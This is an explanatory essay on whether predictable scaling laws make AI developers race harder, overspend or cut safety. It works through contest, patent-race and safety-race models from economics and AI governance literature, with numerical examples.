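# Does predictable capability scaling intensify racing between AI developers?

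## What is being asked: predictable returns, races and overinvestment

Developers of large AI models can partly forecast the results of a bigger training run before they pay for it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developer adds data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and compute (the computing operations that train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies them). Developers use these curves to set budgets and choose between designs. They are also rivals, and each may gain much from having the strongest model first. Do such forecasts make them race harder and spend too much, or help them hold back together?

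Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would without rivals. A company that hurries only because it wants revenue sooner is not racing.

### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, defines the basic form as

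L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it did not see in training. C is compute, though the same form applies to model size or quantity of data. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get the loss below, A sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

In language models α is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a version with no floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. The typical probability it gives to the correct next piece of text would rise from about 5 per cent to 7 and then to 9. The returns are steady, but each further step takes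 far more compute than the last, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

To make a forecast, a developer trains a series of small models, fits the curve to their results and extends it to the model size it is considering. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend leaving some of the small models out of the fit to check that the curve predicts their results too. They also show that the forecast gets less certain the further the curve is extended, because a small error in the exponent has a larger effect and a change in the data or the training method can shift the curve itself. Within a single family of models, the method can be very accurate. *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of about 0.6 per cent in one test.

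Predictable loss does not make ability at a particular task predictable, however. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion version 8 per cent and the 175-billion version 80 per cent, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Developers can forecast a broad average well, and that average tends to correlate with usefulness across many tasks.

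### Patent races and equilibrium

Economists have a standard model, called a patent race even when no patent is involved, for rivals who spend on research when the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can spend either 10 or 30. If they spend the same amount, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one spends more, its chance rises to 80%. When both spend 10, each can expect a net gain of 50 − 10 = 40. But either firm could then switch to 30 and expect 80 − 30 = 50. Once one has switched, the other does better by matching it (50 − 30 = 20) than by staying at 10 (20 − 10 = 10). Both end up spending 30 and expecting 20, half of what each could expect if both spent 10.

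That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory shows which outcomes are stable, but not which one the friends will reach.

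Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter test that helps with the many races that unfold over time. Each player has a plan for every situation that might arise, and would still want to follow it if that situation occurred. This rules out threats and promises that nobody would carry out. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies the test to two firms whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster, ruinous to both, the further the leader pushes it. Either firm can stop for good, and the other sees it at once. At some level of technology, a firm whose rival has just stopped would rather stop too than take on more risk. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at that level, its rival will follow, so neither goes further.

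### Four meanings of "predictable"

Writers on AI competition use "predictable" and "uncertain" for several different things, and the models react differently to each.

In the simplest sense, predictable returns mean that all rivals know whether the investment will pay off. Before GPT-3, a company could reasonably doubt that a language model of that size was worth building, but much less so afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues charted a burst of similar models announced about a year later by companies including Baidu and Huawei in China, Naver in Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel and DeepMind in Britain. They took this as a sign of strong economic and prestige incentives. The timing is also consistent with GPT-3 having publicly demonstrated that such models were worth building, though cheaper hardware or projects already under way could also explain it.

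Predictability can also mean that luck plays a smaller part in who wins. Theorists use the term decisiveness for how reliably the stronger effort beats the weaker one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models decisiveness as a parameter. When it is zero, the race is a coin toss, and as it grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be high where a new technology is an iteration of an old one, and low where researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If two AI developers train the same kind of model and one has ten times the other's compute, their contest to reach a lower loss is decisive, whereas a contest to find an undiscovered training method is not.

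In a third sense, returns are predictable when an investor has less to learn by waiting. An investor facing a cost it cannot recover may prefer to wait for more information, and economists call the gain from doing so the option value of waiting. Pilot runs can provide that information early. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models of increasing size as film recommenders, a task the models had not been specially trained for, and extrapolated the trend. Matching the best specialised systems would have taken about 800 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. A company considering that product could drop the idea without building the model or waiting for another company to fail at it. Returns can be predictable in this sense even when a developer does not know whether the investment will pay off. The developer may be very unsure about a training run and still gain nothing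 by delaying it, if doing the run is the only way to learn the result.

Finally, a rival's position may be predictable from its visible inputs. Someone who trusts the scaling law and knows how many chips a rival is using for training can estimate how good its model will be. The estimate will be less accurate if the rival has found a more efficient method and kept it secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as one of three measures meant to let outsiders follow its pace.

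These meanings are easy to confuse. Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible encourages states to race. But the quantity they vary has its effect in the model by making it less certain which state wins, so they describe the first meaning while largely computing the effect of decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more careful on this point. They vary decisiveness separately from what states know about each other's capabilities, and find that the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

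### Spending, speed and care

"Racing harder" is just as vague. It may mean that rivals spend more in total, that the technology arrives sooner, or that rivals take less care over safety.

Faster development and higher spending often occur together, but either can happen without the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the common argument that a race would shorten the time available for safety work and draw people and money away from it. However, a developer that uses small runs to find the best design wastes less on failures, so it may finish its model sooner on the same budget. In the patent race above, the firms spend three times as much as they need to, but nothing in the example makes the invention arrive earlier.

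*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the companies put half their compute into capabilities research and finish in 18 months. A company that halves that share finishes in about 22 months rather than 36, because its stock of chips keeps growing and research speed falls proportionally less than the compute devoted to it. Full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in the model. Companies can take more care while still racing, and making them all raise their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute lowers the chance to about 54 per cent. A common rule that slows them all, so that the period lasts 69 months, lowers it to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per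 cent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements, so the differences between cases matter more than the exact figures.

Real policies can address one outcome without addressing another. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan observes, sets no limit on speed.

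Theoretical models also cover only part of the question. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that development costs firms nothing and that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate regardless of what they do. The model is informative about speed and the risk of disaster, but not about overspending. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states trade safety against performance but do not choose a budget or a date.

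Whether firms overinvest also depends on the benchmark. The two firms in the patent race overinvest by 40 relative to what would be best for them jointly. The best level for society might be different, because users would gain if the extra spending brought the invention forward, and bystanders would lose if it raised the chance of an accident. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff and leaves out both customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

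### Racing, and being rewarded for it

People can develop AI quickly and at great expense even when their situation doesn't reward them for it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI industry to a room of champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. It also describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Whether the situation actually rewards racing matters because companies and governments justify putting other people at risk, and giving up on agreements, by saying that their rivals are bound to race.

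It also affects how to read the evidence. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then solves for how strongly competition would have to reward speed to make this rational, rather than measuring how strongly it does. If the companies are overestimating the prize or underestimating the danger, they would behave the same way with weaker incentives. Roussel and colleagues instead ask what states ought to do given the payoffs. In their model, a pause serves each state's own interest once the harm from losing control of the technology is great enough, but the model does not show whether any government believes the harm would be that great.

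### Two hypotheses

On one view, predictability intensifies racing because it removes the risk that used to deter investors. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic set out the reasoning in 2022. In most speculative research, an institution commits an open-ended sum for an uncertain result. A scaling law lets it compare a known cost with a fairly well-known gain, which makes the spending easier to defend internally. They expected this to lead to more large models. Since rivals can all fit the same kind of curve, they may all reach the same conclusion at about the same time. The argument holds only if risk was a real obstacle. A company that cares only about average returns would not spend more just because the range of outcomes had narrowed. A forecast can also discourage investment, as it did for the film recommender.

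The opposing view is that predictability lets competitors see and trust one another's restraint. Many say they want such restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement very hard to get. If the obstacle is that developers cannot tell whether their rivals have slowed down, making progress easier to track should help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster. The argument holds only if rivals prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race and notice a breach soon enough to respond.

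In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a proposal of this second kind. He published OpenAI's loss over time and suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He recommends loss as a research tool partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two developers could report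 the same loss and have models of very different ability.

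## Theory: one-shot contests, where less luck means more spending between equals

The two firms in the patent race above could spend only 10 or 30. Economists more often let rivals choose any amount, and use a formula to turn their spending into odds. In the most common version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, firm 1 spends x, firm 2 spends y, and firm 1 wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

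The exponent m measures decisiveness. If firm 1 spends twice as much as firm 2, its chance of winning is 50 per cent at m = 0, 59 per cent at m = 0.5, 67 per cent at m = 1 and 80 per cent at m = 2. When m is infinite, economists call the contest an all-pay auction, because both firms pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets anything.

Each firm chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Firms that respond to each other over time can behave quite differently.

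### What equal rivals spend

Suppose the prize is worth V to both firms. Firm 1 expects to gain V × x^m / (x^m + y^m) − x, and it keeps raising x until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize:

m × V × x^(m−1) × y^m / (x^m + y^m)² = 1

The firms are identical, so both should spend the same amount. Setting y = x reduces the condition to mV/(4x) = 1, which gives x = mV/4.

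With a prize of 100, total spending is therefore 25 at m = 0.5, 50 at m = 1 and 100 at m = 2. When the firms are level, a firm that raises its spending by 1 per cent improves its chance of winning by m/4 of a percentage point. The less luck matters, the larger this gain is, so each firm has more reason to spend extra to edge ahead, and the other keeps matching it. At m = 2, each firm spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is zero.

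The formula stops working above m = 2, where it would have each firm spend more than half the prize for half a chance of winning it. A firm would do better to stay out. The firms then have to choose their spending at random, so that neither can anticipate the other. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan cite a proof in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests* that every contest with m of 2 or more has an equilibrium equivalent to the all-pay auction. In that equilibrium, expected spending between equals stays at 100.

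One of the two firms wins the prize however little they spend, so together they would do best by spending almost nothing. By that benchmark, all of their spending is overinvestment, and raising m from 0.5 to 2 quadruples it. Adding rivals also increases it. At m = 1, n firms spend a total of (n − 1)/n of the prize, or 67 with three firms and 80 with five. Hinnosaar (2018) derives this result in *Optimal sequential contests* and also shows that the total rises when later firms can see what earlier ones have spent.

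### Why a patent race has the same form

The contest formula can be derived from a well-known model of research. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays x at the outset and then has a constant chance h(x) of making the discovery at each moment. The first to make it takes the prize. If firm 1 has a 2 per cent chance each month and firm 2 has a 1 per cent chance, firm 1 is twice as likely to make the discovery first. If firm 1 pays x and firm 2 pays y, firm 1 wins with probability h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), and setting h(x) = x^m gives the contest formula. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, use this correspondence to apply results from one kind of model to the other. The correspondence is exact if the firms don't mind waiting for the prize, but if they do, they spend somewhat less.

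In a patent race, m is the percentage by which a firm's rate of discovery rises when it spends 1 per cent more. Loury assumes that research eventually has diminishing returns. If returns diminish from the start, doubling the budget less than doubles the rate of discovery, so m is below 1 and two equal firms together spend less than half the value of the prize. For m to reach 2, doubling the budget would have to quadruple the rate. Loury's model therefore fits the search for an unknown idea better than it fits a larger training run, where decisiveness is high because chance plays little part, not because spending has increasing returns.

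Spending is also useful in Loury's model because it brings the discovery forward. As more firms join, each spends less, but the first discovery comes earlier on average. For any given number of firms, each still spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. Too many firms also enter by the same benchmark, which counts the gain from speed but treats the prize as the whole value of the discovery. It therefore leaves out benefits to customers and any danger to the public.

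### Learning in advance what the prize is worth

So far "predictable" has meant that luck plays little part in who wins. The rivals can also learn from a forecast whether the investment will pay off at all, and that has a different effect.

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of working, and the prize is 200 if it works and zero if it fails. If two firms don't know whether it will work, they treat the prize as worth 100, and at m = 1 each spends 25. If both find out beforehand, each spends 50 when the technology works and nothing when it fails, which still averages 25. Spending is proportional to the prize, so the extra spending after good news exactly offsets the saving after bad news. *Information in Tullock contests* gives the general result that if each unit of effort costs the same and the players have the same information, neither expected effort nor expected payoff changes when they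 become better informed.

This makes the history of any successful technology a poor guide to how predictability affects spending. An observer who looked only at that technology would see spending double once the forecast arrived, and might blame predictability for a race. The observer would miss the money that firms saved on technologies that failed.

The neutral result assumes that firms care only about their average payoff, can raise any sum at the same cost, and pay nothing to enter. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the answer, though not always in the same direction.

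The argument of Ganguli and colleagues depends on risk aversion. Suppose each firm's owner starts with wealth of 100 and values money logarithmically, so that losing a given sum hurts more than winning it pleases. Each spends about 15.6 without the forecast. With it, each spends about 36.4 when the technology works and nothing when it fails, or 18.2 on average. The forecast therefore raises average spending by about a sixth. Other kinds of risk aversion can give other results. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy 2014) shows for one class of contests that players gain from public information if their relative risk aversion (their dislike of gambling a given share of their wealth) increases with wealth, and lose if it decreases.

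When finance is limited, the forecast can lower average spending. If the firms that care only about averages can each raise no more than 30, they still spend 25 each without the forecast. With it, they want to spend 50 when the technology works but can spend only 30, so their average falls to 15. The effect is milder for a firm that can borrow more, but only on worse terms. *Information in Tullock contests* confirms that when the cost of effort steepens fast enough, better-informed players exert less effort on average.

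With a fixed cost of entry, the effect of a forecast depends on the size of that cost. If entering costs 20, both firms enter even without a forecast, and they spend 90 in total. With a forecast, they avoid the entry cost when the technology fails, and average total spending drops to 70. If entering costs 30, only one firm enters while the outcome is uncertain, because two would each expect to lose 5. That firm has no rival, so it spends only the 30 it costs to enter. Once both firms know the technology works, both enter, each expecting a profit of 20, and they spend 160 in total. Averaged over success and failure, the forecast raises total spending from 30 to 80.

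In the contest model, that last case is the clearest way that knowledge of feasibility alone could start a race. The surge of large language models after GPT-3 would fit this case if the firms that built them had stayed out earlier because they were unsure of the outcome.

### Unequal rivals

Rivals are seldom equal, and when they are unequal, less luck can reduce spending. Suppose the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger side and a smaller amount, v₂, to the weaker. Total spending is then v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂) at m = 1, and averages v₂(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₁) in an all-pay auction.

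| Weaker side's value | Total at m = 1 | Total in an all-pay auction | Highest total at any m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100, from m = 2 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 41.6, near m = 1.4 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 12 | 16.7, just below m = 1 |

In an all-pay auction where the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, the weaker side will never bid more than 20, so the stronger never needs to either. But if the stronger side always bid 20, the weaker would stay out, and the stronger could then win with a lower bid. Both therefore have to vary their bids unpredictably. The stronger side bids anything from 0 to 20 and averages 10, while the weaker side stays out four times in five and averages 2 overall. At m = 1, the weaker side always takes part because luck gives it one chance in six of winning, and the stronger side spends 13.9 to keep that chance small.

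Fang (2002) made the original comparison in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*. Mealem and Nitzan show in *Contest effort* that the contest with luck produces more total spending when 2v₁² is greater than (v₁ + v₂)², or equivalently when v₂ is below √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of v₁. They argue that competition in an all-pay auction weakens quickly as the gap between the sides widens, whereas luck keeps the weaker side competing.

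The same threshold applies if both sides value the prize equally but one pays more for each unit of progress. Removing luck reduces total spending when the weaker side's unit costs are more than about 2.4 times the stronger's. A scaling law that reduced the role of luck would therefore push two well-matched developers to spend more, but might lead a developer with a large cost disadvantage to give up.

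Epstein and colleagues prove that whenever the values differ, some m below 2 produces more spending than the all-pay auction, so spending does not simply rise with m up to the threshold and fall beyond it. According to *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022), the spending-maximizing m falls as the rivals become more unequal, as the last column of the table illustrates. Spending between unequal rivals is highest when effort counts for a lot but the weaker side still has some chance of winning.

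Anything that brings unequal rivals closer together can therefore raise total spending. In an all-pay auction with values of 100 and 50, Epstein and colleagues show that handicapping the stronger side until the two are evenly matched raises the total from 37.5 to 75. A cap on spending can also raise the total, a result Fang credits to Che and Gale. With values of 100 and 20, a cap of 9 leads both sides to always bid 9, which raises the total from 12 to 18, because the stronger side can no longer deter the weaker one. Fang proves that a cap does not raise total spending in the contest with m = 1.

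### Adding safety

Nobody in these contests can cause an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they can, because rivals with fixed resources compete by taking less care. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, each with a capability c drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

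Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability are large compared with the speed a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. With two teams and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

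| μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. A leader ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to complete safety. At that level, the runner-up could overtake it only by cutting its own precautions until winning was worth no more to it than losing. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

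When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, and weak teams take risks. A reckless team then wins only if both teams are weak. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability, so the last two columns of the table diverge. Lower enmity can reverse the order of those columns. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge.

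The safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak has no particular reason to think that cutting corners will change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. With a scaling law, a developer can roughly predict what capability its own resources will produce. If the model is right, that knowledge alone makes the race more dangerous, even before anyone publishes anything.

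More teams increase the risk if capabilities are public or wholly unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk when μ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how a contract might have the same effect as lower enmity. If every team promised half of any winnings to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own profits, enmity of 1 would act like enmity of 0.5, and a leader that was 0.3 ahead would double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

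Armstrong and colleagues prove that better information can make self-interested teams less careful, but their proof depends on several assumptions. They assume that each unit of care reduces speed by one unit, that a disaster hurts all teams equally and that luck plays no part in who finishes first. Teams also cannot buy more capability, so overspending cannot occur in their model.

### Knowing a rival's strength when luck matters

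Emery-Xu, Park and Trager put luck back in. In their model two states, rather than several teams, compete for a dangerous military technology, and the payoffs are otherwise those of Armstrong and colleagues. With η for enmity, state i expects

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

Its performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but the better performer is no longer sure to win. State i wins with probability

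e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This logistic function depends on the difference between the rivals' performances, whereas the contest formula at the start of this section depends on the ratio of their spending, so values of m in the two are not comparable. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20.

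Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness (m) raises the risk of disaster whenever states know nobody's capability or only their own, unless the risk is zero. States prefer not to cut corners if doing so probably won't change the winner. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of this case, the risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly above m = 20.

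The knowledge conditions are the same as before, and it is still never safer for states to know their own capability than to know nobody's. But whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge now depends on how much luck matters. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

Public knowledge slows the race between states that discover they are far apart in capability, but it tempts states that discover they are nearly level to cut safety, since a small cut could decide the race. This temptation grows with m. Two equally capable states that know they are equal settle on safety of 2/(mη), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With η = 0.9, safety is only 0.11 at m = 20, but it rises to 0.37 at m = 6 and is complete once m falls to about 2.2.

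When each state knows only its own strength, the danger changes less with m. It comes from weak states that take risks because they suspect they are behind. Such a state does not know how close its rival is, and on average the gap is wide enough that a modest change in m hardly alters its odds. States that can see each other's strength therefore become cautious again sooner as luck becomes more important. Below the crossover, openness helps mainly by stopping weak states from gambling in a race they have little chance of winning.

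How much public knowledge adds to the risk at high decisiveness also depends on how widely capabilities vary. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues describe the limit where luck vanishes. For μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, they give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is private or public. The extra danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues found at those settings therefore arises in races that are highly decisive but still leave something to chance. With μ = 2, public knowledge is more dangerous even in the limit, with a risk of 38 per cent compared with 30 per cent under private knowledge.

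They also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Risk rises because each state's precautions then also protect its rival, so each relies more on the other to take them. High decisiveness makes enmity more harmful, so a race can become extremely dangerous even between states that are not bitter enemies.

If a scaling law makes the stronger AI developer more likely to win, it raises m, and risk generally goes up. If it also lets rivals infer each other's strength from their chips, their strengths become closer to public knowledge, which is dangerous in a close and decisive race but can help in other cases. The same scaling law may do both, and the second effect is most dangerous when the first is strong.

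Emery-Xu and colleagues take m as given and known to everyone. They point out that beliefs about m could matter as much as its true value, since a state that thinks its rival expects a decisive race may cut corners even if it doesn't expect one itself. In their model, neither state can stay out of the race.

### Certainty and the choice to pause

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. A state that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe. One that races has a 15 per cent chance if it wins, an assumption informed by expert surveys. They value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by C, which can exceed 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than losing.

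They describe the parameter σ as technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the one with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same logistic function, with m in place of 1/σ.

When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. A joint pause is then stable only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is at least 1.6. At σ = 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance to only 68 per cent, and a joint pause is stable if C is at least about 0.8. For a state to pause while its rival races, C must reach 8.9 at σ = 0.1 but only 2.2 at σ = 0.2.

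The thresholds are sensitive to the assumed danger. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, a joint pause at σ = 0.1 would need a C of at least 2.9. Cutting the risk also reduces the speed a state gains by racing, because the model uses one number for both.

Roussel and colleagues attribute these results to certainty about feasibility, but superintelligence never turns out to be impossible in their model, because one state or the other always wins, however large σ is.

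Adding the possibility that the technology is impossible would not change the thresholds. In that case there would be no prize and no catastrophe, so each state would end up in the same position whether it had paused or raced. A lower chance of success would therefore shrink the gains and dangers of racing in the same proportion. Doubts about feasibility would favour a pause only if racing had a downside even when the technology failed, and in this model it has none.

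## Theory: races over time, where a trailing firm may give up or be encouraged

In a one-shot contest, a weaker firm chooses its budget once and hopes to win by luck. Most research races last for years, and the firms can see at least roughly who is ahead. A firm that falls behind can save the rest of its budget by leaving, and a leader that expects this may try to make it leave. Whether a follower has any reason to stay therefore depends partly on what firms can predict about their own and each other's progress.

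### How a small head start can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a tiny lead can be enough to drive a rival out. In their simplest model, two firms do the same research at the same yearly cost, but Firm 1 starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience, so research loses money at first and becomes profitable only later. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit, but if both carried on to the end, each would expect a loss.

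If both keep working, firm 1 will be the first to reach the point where staying to the end is profitable even against a determined rival, and from then on it will never leave. Firm 2 has less experience, so at that moment it would still lose money by staying, and it has to quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start. Firm 2 would bear the early losses only if it could hope to outlast firm 1. It can't, so it drops out at once, and firm 1 does the research alone. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Preemption means acting early to get ahead of a rival or keep it out.

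The result holds even when the discovery itself is unpredictable. Firm 2 would leave even if it started only a day late and had an almost even chance of making the discovery first, because it would have no prospect of leapfrogging, which here means overtaking the leader in accumulated experience and becoming the favourite.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that when luck plays no part in a race to a finishing line, the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. In the one-shot all-pay auction, by contrast, the weaker side sometimes bids and the stronger side has to spend something to beat it.

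### How a follower gets back in

Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model in two ways that let a follower compete. One change splits the research into two stages, such as finding a workable concept and turning it into a product. A firm needs luck to complete the first stage, and everyone sees when it does. A follower that completes it first becomes the favourite, and the former leader may then quit.

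Depending on the costs and probabilities, the follower may still leave at the start, stay until a fixed date, or stay indefinitely unless the leader completes the first stage early. The follower may leave at a fixed date because a breakthrough becomes less valuable to it over time. An early breakthrough would drive the leader out, but the leader eventually has so much experience that it would continue even from behind.

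The other change is a detection lag, so each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends. In this version, research involves no luck. A firm wins by completing a set number of steps, and in each period it can take no steps, one step at a low cost, or two steps at more than double that cost. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are exactly tied, each has an even chance of winning.

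Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 6 and two cost 16. When the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two away, neither can afford to be predictable:

- If the follower always quit, the leader would take the cheap single step, and the follower could then catch up by sprinting.
- If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted 10.

In equilibrium, the leader sprints 68 per cent of the time, and the follower quits 80 per cent of the time and earns nothing on average. A follower two or more steps behind always quits. Once the follower quits, the leader finishes at the slower, cheaper pace.

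Level firms spend far more. With six steps left, both sprint to the end and spend 96 between them, whereas a firm working alone would spend 36 and take twice as long. When they are level further from the finish, they mix quitting, walking and sprinting, and competition uses up all their expected profit. A larger prize lengthens the stretch over which level firms sprint, but has no effect once one firm is two steps ahead.

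A follower can catch up only by making progress the leader has not yet seen, so halving the detection lag halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. As the lag shrinks to zero, only firms that are exactly level compete, and any lead gives the leader a monopoly again.

Predictability in the fourth sense, where firms can infer a rival's position from its visible inputs, therefore reduces racing in this model by discouraging the follower. Quick detection also reduces racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but by letting both firms stop together.

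A follower can also look for a riskier way to make progress. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), each firm can advance steadily or choose a method whose results vary widely, and only the firm currently ahead can win. A follower not too far behind always chooses the risky method, even if it is slower on average, because the steady method would leave it behind. Once the gap is large enough, the follower quits.

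The leader usually prefers the steady method. But if the risky method is somewhat faster on average, the leader may also adopt it when the follower is close to quitting, because a little luck would end the race. As the variation in the risky method's results shrinks to zero, a tiny lead is again enough to make the follower quit. A scaling law that applied to every available method would have that effect. If it applied only to the established method, the model suggests that a trailing developer would turn to methods with unpredictable results.

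### Effort when firms are level and when they are apart

Firms can also adjust how hard they work, rather than either giving up immediately or racing to the end. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to their earlier model and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a race with two stages of equal difficulty. Each firm chooses its speed, meaning its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and each extra bit of speed costs more than the last. When the follower catches up, both firms work harder, because the former leader has more to lose than when it was ahead and the former follower has more to win. Each firm also responds to the other's higher speed by raising its own, so together they spend more than would maximise their joint profit.

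The size of the effect shows in a simple case with no fixed costs or discounting, where the cost of research rises with the square of its speed. Suppose each firm starts by spending at a rate of 10 a year:

| State of the race | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | – | – | 20 |
| One firm a stage ahead | 11.2 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| Both in the second stage | – | – | 69.2 |

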